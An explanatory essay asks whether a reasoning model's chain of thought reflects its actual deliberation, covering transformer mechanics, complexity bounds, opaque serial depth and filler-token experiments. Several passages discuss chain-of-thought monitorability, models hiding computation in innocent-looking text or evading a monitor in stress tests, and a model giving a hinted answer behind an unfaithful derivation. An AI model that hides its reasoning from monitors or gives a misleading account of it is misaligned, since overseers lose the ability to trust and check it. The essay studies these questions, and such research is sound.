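# Whether chain-of-thought tokens reflect a language model's actual deliberation

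## What reasoning tokens are and what it would mean for them to be deliberation

A reasoning model is a large language model that its developers have trained to write at length before it answers. The text it writes between the question and the final answer is its chain of thought, and the words and parts of words that make up this text are reasoning tokens. A hard problem can take many of them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The chain of thought often reads like a person working something out, with false starts, second thoughts and checks.

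Companies and researchers commonly treat this text as the model's thinking, and its length as the amount of thinking. OpenAI's guide describes a setting for how much the model should think. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) charts the growing length of a model's responses during training and calls it an increase in thinking time. Letting a model write more, which developers call test-time scaling, tends to improve its answers, but that doesn't show that the tokens record deliberation.

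Whether reasoning tokens are deliberation matters for proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which AI acts on what people would want after thinking longer. Such proposals partly rely on sped-up reflection, the idea of running the same person's thinking faster so that more thought fits into a given time. If reasoning tokens are deliberation and their number measures how much occurs, a model that writes for longer may be doing something similar. Otherwise, a long chain of thought is no reason to treat its conclusion as better considered.

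### How a model produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next.

It begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the sequence. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in that model), and each layer adds something to them. As McCormick (2025) explains, the whole process is additive: the vector that comes out is the one that went in plus everything the layers contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For one token position,

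$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the layer's attention part adds and $m_\ell$ is what its feed-forward part adds. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Attention is where positions exchange information. From the residual stream at each position the layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and adds up the values found there, giving more weight to those whose keys match.

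After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. Sampling then picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature $T$ sets how often sampling picks a lower-scoring token.

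The sampled token is then appended to the sequence, and the next forward pass starts from the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means appending. The loop is the same for the chain of thought and the answer, but the two differ in how people use them and in what training rewards.

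### Two routes to the answer

Work done during the chain of thought can reach the answer through the text. When a model writes "340", that token is fed back into the first layer, and every layer can use it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that a transformer has no other way to get information from a later layer back to an earlier one. A chain of dependent steps too long for the layers to complete in sequence therefore has to pass through the written tokens, which the paper compares to working memory. Each token carries only a tiny part of the information that the residual stream held when the model produced it. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a single token can carry at most 17 bits.

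Intermediate results can also reach the answer through stored activations. Later positions read the keys and values from earlier positions, which the software stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. These come from the middle of the network and can contain results that no written word expresses. A model might work out a partial product at the position of the word "so", and a later position could use it, while a reader sees only "so". Stored activations can pass information only to higher layers, so what layer 20 computes at one position can feed layer 21 at a later position, but never layer 5.

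An experiment in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) shows the second route. The experimenters gave a model the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" and, without changing the text, replaced the activations at "Italy" with activations for "France" from another prompt. The model answered "Paris" when they made the swap before the top third of the layers but "Rome" when they made it within the top third, which suggests that later positions had by then already gathered the relevant information from that word. The swapped word was part of the question, not a reasoning token, but the model processes both through the same mechanism.

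Levy and colleagues describe the tokens as the only thing that persists from one forward pass to the next, which seems to deny this second route. They argue that the KV cache contains nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. That is correct, since the same network given the same tokens produces the same activations, but the recomputation also restores the partial results that the model never wrote out.

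Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person may read the board and add one word. Only what is on the board carries over, but the person may do several sums mentally before writing one result, and may use private abbreviations. The analogy leaves out that a transformer, on rereading the board, repeats every earlier thought exactly, at the word where it first occurred. The tokens therefore determine what the model computes, but someone who reads them as English can still miss much of that computation.

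### What training rewards

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Guo and colleagues describe a simple version of this process for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the format, so it placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained.

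For each question, the algorithm samples a group of responses and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. It credits every token in those responses, including any that contributed nothing. The algorithm needs many attempts before it reinforces tokens that help more than tokens that happened to be present.

During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its reflections, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". The word might have spread because training rewarded correct answers and responses containing it ended in correct answers more often. That does not show whether the word marks a real change in what the network is computing.

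Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought under this kind of training to the network's internal activations, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to the final answer. The model therefore gains nothing directly by hiding a consideration, which supports reading the chain of thought as a report, but it also gains nothing by stating one unless writing it down helps it reach the answer.

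R1-Zero's reasoning text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking and then also trained for consistent language. Some of the model's resemblance to a person thinking is therefore deliberate. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that his company has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning, but that this rule is getting harder to apply. The models now reason in between messages to people, messages to other AIs and uses of tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages and tool uses.

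### What users see and what they pay for

A model runs a forward pass to generate each reasoning token, just as it does for each answer token. Providers charge the same rate for both and report how many reasoning tokens were used. In an example from OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, so the customer doesn't see about 86% of the output they pay for.

OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning tokens but offers a summary on request. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default. The customer still pays for the full reasoning, so the billed token count does not match the visible one. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its early reasoning model o1-preview mainly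 to protect it from pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Korbak and colleagues explain that once users can read the raw text, a company has legal and reputational reasons to train it to look safe, and it may then stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.

A summary is thus one model's account of a text that may or may not accurately describe another model's computation. OpenAI's guide includes the summary produced for the question "What is the capital of France?" It describes the model as planning to be brief and considering adding a hint of the city's charm. The answer was one plain sentence that didn't mention the city's charm. Nobody can tell from the summary whether anything in the network corresponded to that thought, or even whether the raw chain of thought mentioned it. Researchers who want to study raw text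 have to use models whose developers release the weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, or work inside the companies. Ordinary users of the closed models can see exactly how many reasoning tokens were generated but can't read them.

### A working definition of deliberation

When a person or a committee deliberates, the outcome is open at the start, they weigh considerations, and the weighing helps to settle the outcome. A hiring committee that chose its candidate before the meeting and then goes through the files is not deliberating, because the outcome was not open. A committee that draws lots is not deliberating either, because it weighs nothing. If the members argue over the files and the chair then appoints a relative regardless of what they said, the committee weighed the candidates, but the weighing did not help to settle the outcome.

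"Open" here means that the state of the process at the start does not yet settle the result, so different considerations along the way would have led to a different one. A process can be open in this sense and still be deterministic, as a language model is once its random draws are fixed. The definition also does not require consciousness or language. A network could deliberate entirely in its activations while producing text about something else, which is why it makes sense to ask whether the tokens *reflect* deliberation.

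*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related definition of reasoning. It draws on John Locke's idea that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it searches for others to connect them. Formally, a process moves from state to state, $s_t = f_t(s_{t-1})$, and halts at the first state that satisfies a goal condition. The process is a search because both the choice of the next step and the moment of stopping depend on the intermediate states. This definition covers the open outcome and the work that settles it, but it does not require weighing, since a long calculation with no competing considerations could qualify. The halting rule is still useful because it excludes from the search anything a model writes after first meeting the goal, however thoughtful it sounds.

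### Dependence, faithfulness and quantity

Three questions about reasoning tokens are easy to confuse. The first is whether the answer causally depends on the chain of thought, meaning that it would change if the content of the chain of thought changed. The second is whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. The third is whether the number of tokens measures how much the model deliberated.

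Suppose someone asks a model how many bottles there are in 17 crates of 24. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that four more seventeens, added one at a time, make 68, and that the total is 408. Suppose also that the network recalled 17 × 4 = 68 from training instead of adding the seventeens. The model still uses the written 68 to compute the total, so if an experimenter changed it to 78, the model would answer 418. The answer therefore depends on the written reasoning, even though that reasoning misdescribes how the model got 68.

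Now suppose that the network works out 340, 68 and 408 internally while it processes the question, and then writes down exactly those steps. The report is faithful, but changing the written 68 to 78 no longer affects the final answer, because that answer draws on the 408 in the stored activations.

The number of reasoning tokens can track the amount of computation without dependence or faithfulness, and the reverse is also possible. Developers could train a model to print one dot for every partial product it computes internally, so that it prints two dots for 17 × 24 and three for 17 × 246. The number of dots would match the amount of work, but the dots would not report any step, and replacing them with commas would not change the answer. Conversely, a model might write the steps correctly, use them, and then write another 300 tokens restating the question and rechecking a total that can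 no longer change. Dependence and faithfulness would hold for the steps it used, but most of the token count would not reflect work that contributed to the answer.

Dependence is also easy to show in a trivial form. If a model ends its chain of thought with "408" and then copies the number into its answer, changing the number will change the answer, but this shows only that the model can copy. It therefore matters which part of the text an experimenter changes.

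A model could in principle depend on tokens that are much less faithful than a misdescribed multiplication. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, ...), each of which is built from the earlier ones. The program could add 10 to every term when storing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, so its notes would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. It needs every note, but a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about all of them. Korbak and colleagues grant that a language model could use tokens in some such private sense, but by default they expect it to use words as people do, because training on vast amounts of human text leaves a strong tendency to do so. Levy and colleagues also allow for such a bias, so the disagreement is about how far it can be relied on, which experiments have to settle.

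Models differ in how much computation they do for each token. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. Fortune (2026) described the result as a chain of thought that is partly no longer in natural language. The machine-learning writer Raschka objects that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, but does not suppress any visible text. The model may therefore need fewer reasoning tokens for the same problem. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Pachocki did not deny the report, but put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Even a factor of two would mean that the same number of tokens can involve quite different amounts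 of computation in different models, whatever share of it is deliberation.

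## What theory says written steps can compute and what filler cannot

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, can put limits on how much a model computes for each token it writes. It also supplies the best argument that reasoning tokens are part of the computation, which is that a chain of steps too long for the model's layers has to pass through the text. Researchers have turned this argument into theorems and, more recently, into numbers for particular models. These results describe what a model could do with its tokens but don't establish how it actually uses them.

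### Serial and parallel work

One person adding 1,024 numbers has to do 1,023 additions in a row. A large enough group could add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. The group also does 1,023 additions, but it does all the additions in a round at the same time.

Some tasks don't split up like this. For example, you can generate a sequence by starting with a whole number and repeatedly halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Nobody knows a general shortcut to the thousandth number in the sequence, so a group of helpers would spend most of their time waiting for the previous result.

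Theorists describe this difference using circuits. A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that run from inputs to outputs without looping back. Its size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path through the gates, which measures how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that with one processor for every gate, the time a computation takes depends on its depth, however many gates it has. A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, so it does a lot of work in parallel, but it can do only limited work in sequence unless it generates tokens.

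### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists have proved that a transformer that answers in a single forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth is fixed regardless of input length and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its cube. The circuits may use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on. Addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC0.

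The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and that for an input of $n$ tokens the network stores each number with at most about $\log n$ bits. Each layer then consists of multiplications and long sums of short numbers, which threshold circuits of constant depth can compute. A fixed stack of such circuits still has constant depth. Without the limit on precision, a single activation could store many intermediate results in its digits, and the proof would fail.

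According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the published results bound the depth by either a constant or a multiple of $\log n$, depending on the assumptions. The choice of gates alone can make this difference. A threshold gate with $n$ inputs counts as one step, but building it from two-input gates needs a tree whose depth grows with $\log n$.

Suppose someone rearranges five different cups $n$ times, following a written list, and asks where each cup ends up. Most theorists believe that no TC0 circuit can solve this for lists of every length, but this is a conjecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another example, planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. An ordinary computer can solve the standard version of that problem in polynomial time, but no circuit of logarithmic depth can if widely believed conjectures hold. The limit on transformers is proven, but the claim that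 it rules out these tasks depends on these conjectures.

### What written steps add

A transformer that is allowed to write intermediate steps can easily solve the cup problem by writing down the order of the cups after each rearrangement. The next forward pass then only has to apply one more rearrangement to that order.

The general theorem is that fixed-depth transformers allowed to write polynomially many tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They can't solve more because each forward pass takes polynomial time, so polynomially many passes do too.

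The proof shows that the transformer can solve all of them by having it imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote in one step, the direction it moved and its new internal state. To produce the next token, the transformer computes the machine's position on the tape and uses attention to find the symbol the machine last wrote there. This takes the same number of layers however long the machine has been running.

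The proof needs stronger assumptions than the TC0 bound. The network needs enough precision to tell every position apart, again about $\log n$ bits. Attention must pick out exactly the right position instead of spreading over several, and some versions of the proof also need a slightly unusual normalisation step. The model must not make random errors when it chooses tokens. Most importantly, the theorist picks the weights, so the theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. A polynomial number of steps can also be impractically large. An algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps would need a billion tokens for an input of length 1,000.

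### What dots add

If the model writes just as many tokens but every one is a dot, these filler tokens, which theorists also call padding, still add computation. Each dot has its own column of activations, where the model can do separate work. If the task is to check whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero, there are 161,700 ways to choose the three. With enough dots, the model could check a few of these combinations at each position in parallel, then combine the results.

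However, the dots don't add depth. Information can move forwards to later tokens and upwards to higher layers, but it can return to lower layers only through the choice of a token. If that token is always a dot, the network can't feed a result from the top layer back into the lower layers for further computation.

The corresponding theorem is that a transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many filler tokens can still solve only problems in TC0. It makes the same assumptions about layers and precision, and also assumes that the filler depends only on the length of the input. The proof treats the padding as part of a longer input. A circuit for $n$ tokens followed by $n^2$ dots needs more gates than a circuit for $n$ tokens alone, but it is no deeper. Theorists have also proved the converse for such transformers with idealised attention, which can solve every problem in TC0 if given enough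 padding.

If the model decides when to stop writing dots, the number of dots can carry some information. But a number between 1 and 10,000 can convey just over 13 bits, less than a single ordinary token can. Experiments are needed to show whether real models gain anything from filler.

### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a real model has a definite number of layers and a maximum input length. To get figures for real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something that a person can read. They start from the depth of a network as a whole:

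$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes, $C$ is any circuit that computes $f_\theta$ with a number of gates at most polynomial in the network's parameter count, and $P$ is a path through $C$. The formula gives the length of the longest path in the shallowest such circuit. A gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or transform a single number. The size limit rules out a lookup table with an answer for every possible input, which would be shallow but enormous.

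Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one set of points in the computation marked as interpretable and the next. For a language model, these points are normally the input and output tokens.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is not feasible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network itself is such a circuit once its long sums are split into additions of two numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate how to count the depth with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The hidden units then replace a negative total with zero.

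| Layer | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The four units in a layer work in parallel, so they count only once. The first hidden layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add up. Adding four products in pairs takes two rounds.

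The same kind of count for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, gives an upper bound of 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, both at their maximum input lengths. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth, since much of the extra size goes into width. For the smaller model the formula is

$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

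where $T$ is the number of tokens. Length matters so little because a sum over twice as many positions takes only one more round of pairs.

Suppose this smaller model receives a prompt of 1,000 tokens. A single forward pass then has a depth of at most about 4,450. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, each carrying a result that the next one needs, the longest chain can run through every forward pass and reach a depth of about 45 million. If it writes 10,000 dots instead, the answer comes from one pass over 11,000 tokens, with a depth of at most about 4,477. The dots give the model eleven times as many positions to work in but raise the limit on serial depth by less than 1%.

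These figures are all upper bounds. A model that writes 10,000 tokens might use a chain of three dependent steps and fill the rest with repetition, and the bound would still be 45 million. Most of the 4,450 steps of depth are also arithmetic rather than reasoning. Each of the model's 26 layers accounts for about 170 steps, most of which multiply and add up long lists of numbers. The bounds are also loose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that counts depth automatically, and its figures for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand, because it misses ways to merge operations.

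### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as interpretable. If reasoning tokens are not counted as interpretable, the 45 million becomes opaque depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the decision to the user, but suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the tokens, or checking whether training mainly pushed the tokens to resemble human writing.

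Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the second idea into a more specific standard, first on its blog in September 2026 and then in a paper, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Sheffield, Westover and colleagues define NLS depth as the longest path that avoids every "natural-language-rooted" point. For a point to qualify, the model must have started out in pre-training by producing human-understandable material there. Its developers must not have added other kinds of output, such as raw activations or invented tokens, or changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different sort of data. Training must also not send gradients back through the tokens, since that would tune them directly to be useful to later layers.

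A company can check all of this from its design and training plan before it trains a model. The drawback is that the measure does not reflect how readable the text turns out to be. If reinforcement learning garbles a model's chain of thought until nobody can follow it, the tokens still count as natural-language-rooted and NLS depth stays low. A model that reasons in a newly invented vocabulary gets a high depth even though each step is a single discrete token. So does a model whose sentences look normal but come from a network optimised to pack activations into text.

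Sheffield and colleagues also change the gates. They allow any operation that turns two 32-bit values into one, and up to $10^{26}$ gates in total. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a sequence of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and up to 32,768 tokens, this comes to 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. That is less than half of 4,490 for the same network, so a depth figure means little unless the figures beside it follow the same counting rules. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's.

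Sheffield and colleagues found no NLS depth above 17,000 among the open models they examined that reason in text. Depth had grown slowly over recent years because developers had made models write more instead. NLS depth tracks the number of layers, with a few exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because it includes long chains of operations that each take very little compute. Sheffield and colleagues regard this high score as a flaw in their definition, not a sign of more hidden reasoning.

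### Designs that add depth without adding text

The link between written tokens and serial depth holds for ordinary transformers, but other designs can weaken or break it. In COCONUT, the model feeds its final activation vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand of these continuous latent thoughts have a thousand times the depth of one forward pass and leave no text. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, each vector can also hold 65,536 bits (4,096 numbers at 16 bits each), while a token carries at most 17.

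A full-bandwidth transformer passes activations back in this way but also writes ordinary tokens. A reader would see what looks like a normal chain of thought, while any amount of the serial work could happen alongside it in the activations. Counting the tokens would not bound the opaque depth, and replacing them with dots would not remove that depth.

Looped transformers, which reuse layers before producing each token, make a smaller change. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a four-layer model that goes through its middle two layers three times. The layers run in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so four layers do the serial work of eight. A model that repeats its whole stack $k$ times can apply $k$ times as much depth to each token. Its reasoning still has to pass through a token after every $k$ rounds, as it would in an ordinary transformer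 with $k$ times as many layers.

That changes if the rounds of the loop share a KV cache. Normally each round has its own stored keys and values, so the first round at a new token can't use what the last round computed at an earlier one. Suppose a model runs ten rounds per token but saves memory by keeping only five sets of keys and values, so that the sixth round overwrites the first. The first round at the next token then reads the sixth round's results from the previous token. Information can therefore pass from a late stage of the computation to an early one at every token, without going through a word. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that the depth of such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In principle, 10,000 dots would then allow a chain roughly 50,000 rounds long, and the theorem about filler would no longer apply.

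Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how depth scales in most of these designs, and Sheffield and colleagues give the figures for loops. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of the activation vectors, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The table omits constant factors.

| Design | What can move on without readable text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Activations, from lower to higher layers only | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
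| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from each token to the next | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Transformer looped $k$ times | Activations, from the end of the stack to its start | $k$ times one pass |
| Looped transformer with a shared cache | Results of late rounds, to early rounds at later tokens | Grows in proportion to $T$ |
| Continuous latent thoughts | The final vector, to the first layer | One pass times the number of latent steps |
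| Opaque long-term memory | Stored activations, from one session to another | No limit in terms of $L$, $D$ and $T$ |

### The dispute over Astra

These distinctions became a public dispute in September 2026. The Information's report on GPT-6 Astra compared its design to a published looped transformer, according to the online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* It also mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. Kahn (2026) quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler in a Fortune article on safety experts' concerns about Astra. Adler wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

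Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting" and replied that the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides of the exchange had co-written the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability.

If the figure is right, Astra can't think at great length between tokens. *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the argument for finding this reassuring. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody treated that doubling as a threat to oversight. On this view, it makes no difference whether the extra depth comes from adding new layers or rerunning old ones.

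Critics had several replies. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Ryan Greenblatt, one of their co-authors, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model whose depth OpenAI had set low and could easily increase. This is a realistic worry about looped designs. Huginn, the published model to which The Information compared Astra, used up to about 32 loops in most of its training and ran with 64 afterwards, whereas an ordinary transformer's depth is fixed. It is less clear that anyone would want to add loops, because each one uses computation that could go into writing more tokens.

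Researchers also disagree about how low the depth must be for the bound to be useful. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger had proposed counting a model as relying primarily on text if it never does more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. He estimated that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, which would allow 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, consulted experts on circuit complexity and reported that a bound has to be very low to achieve much. He called a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". He probably meant layers rather than single operations, but ordinary models already have around a hundred layers, so his objection applies to more than Astra.

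The cache-sharing objection concerns whether Pachocki's "depth" means the depth for each token or for a whole response, which his statement did not specify. If Astra shared stored results between rounds, the depth for each token could stay within a factor of two of GPT-4 while the depth of a whole response kept growing. His statement would then be false under the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, which takes the longest opaque path through the whole response. There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way.

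Kahn reports that Pachocki promised further details of the architecture, but the essay Pachocki published on 6 September contains none. It attributes the growing difficulty of monitoring partly to models having become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and partly to improved pre-training, which has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning. When the paper by Sheffield and colleagues discussed Astra, it had only press reports and Pachocki's one sentence about depth to draw on. OpenAI had reported that Astra was harder to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible cause, but they call the cause unclear. Astra's strong scores on tests without written reasoning are consistent with either greater depth or improved pre-training.

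### Why necessity does not imply faithfulness

The argument that ordinary transformers must pass long serial work through text is sound, but it does not show that the text is an accurate account of the work.

If a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to pass intermediate results through tokens. The answer then causally depends on those tokens, and changing them will generally change it. In a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, only a few hundred might carry such results. The theory doesn't constrain the rest, which could be padding or false.

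Even the tokens that carry results need not mean what they appear to. The Turing machine proof still works if the transformer writes "cat" for 0 and "dog" for 1, as long as later forward passes process "cat" as 0 and "dog" as 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can in principle hide a computation in innocent-looking text so well that nobody could detect it, and they expect that enough fine-tuning would eventually teach a model to do this.

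A written result can also be correct when the explanation around it is wrong, as with the 68 in the multiplication of 17 by 24. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point about their measure, noting that each token is a snapshot of part of a computation's state and that a series of snapshots does not explain the algorithm linking them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues nevertheless think that chains of thought are usually informative, and they have evidence. In stress tests, researchers chose tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought and asked the models to hide what they were doing from a monitor. The models struggled to hide it, which is a good reason to expect that necessary reasoning will often be readable in current models. But the bound on depth can't explain why the reasoning is in readable English instead of a private code. That is probably because models learned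 to write from human text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that much more reinforcement learning on reasoning could weaken that influence.

The necessity argument also does not cover computation that fits inside a single forward pass. Adopting an answer the user has hinted at takes few steps, so a model could do that in one pass and then write a long, careful derivation of the answer. Each line might be valid, but the text would still leave out the actual reason the model gave that answer.

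Proving that Gemma 3 1B can't do a particular task without writing would require showing that every reasonably sized circuit for that task is deeper than 4,490, the upper bound on the model's depth. Lower bounds like this are notoriously difficult to prove. For most of the problems that people give to reasoning models, the practical way to find out whether one pass is enough is to stop the model from writing and see whether it still gets the answer.

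## Tests with no written reasoning or with filler in its place

Researchers can stop a model from writing out its reasoning by making it answer at once, a condition known as no-CoT, or by putting filler, such as dots, where the chain of thought would go. Filler helps test whether the benefit of a chain of thought comes from what the sentences contain or from the extra positions, where the network can do more work in parallel. If dots help a model as much as sentences do, the benefit comes from the extra positions. Dots seemed to do nothing in 2023, but several recent models gain from them, though much less than from written reasoning.

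### Early null results

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested filler text on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They collected chains of thought for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then replaced each chain with a row of identical tokens, each consisting of three full stops. The rows ranged in length from zero tokens to the length of the longest of 100 chains sampled for the same question. The filler did not raise accuracy on any task. On some tasks accuracy fell slightly as the rows grew, perhaps because the model had seen little text like that in training.

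If the dots had helped, the model could have been doing useful work that did not appear in its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues took the null result as evidence against this, but their tasks left little room for a gain. The written reasoning averaged four sentences and raised accuracy by more than five percentage points on only one task, a set of algebra word problems. The score there rose from 28% to 43%, so the content of the sentences evidently mattered. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so neither sentences nor dots could have raised the score much.

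*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with filler than without it. With filler, GPT-4 gained about ten points on grade-school word problems but showed no clear improvement on three other kinds of maths task.

Researchers now also use the filler test to score individual chains of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "...", because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable, and compares the new answer with the original one:

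$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_{\text{filler}} \neq \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of 1 counts as faithful, but the formula measures causal dependence, so a model can score 1 while misdescribing its steps or 0 while reporting them correctly.

### Training a model to use filler

Training on ordinary text gives a model little incentive to learn to use a row of dots. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to a billion parameters with a special pause token. During pre-training, they inserted pauses at random places in web text, equal to 10% of the sequence length, and did not score the models on predicting them. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer.

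This model beat an ordinary one on eight of the nine tasks. It gained 18 points on finding answers in a passage and 8 on common-sense questions, but on grade-school maths problems, which take several steps of arithmetic, it only went from 7.5% to 8.5%. When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only during fine-tuning, the model improved on fewer tasks and by less, and its maths score fell. A model of this kind apparently has to start learning to use the pauses before fine-tuning.

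Pfau and colleagues studied what kind of training teaches a model to compute over dots. They trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero.

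A list of 12 strings contains 220 sets of three, but only 66 pairs. The activations at each dot can add up one pair, and the next layer can look for a third string that cancels the sum. To teach this method, Pfau and colleagues wrote out the pair sums in half of the training examples and replaced them with dots in the other half. The model then scored 100% on lists of 12 when it was given dots. A model trained without intermediate tokens scored 66%, close to chance, despite making five times as many passes through the data.

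They also checked that the model did relevant computation at the dots. They retrained only the final attention layer of a trained network to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That is close to what an efficient method would need if it used one dot per pair, since this model had roughly twice as many dots as pairs to add.

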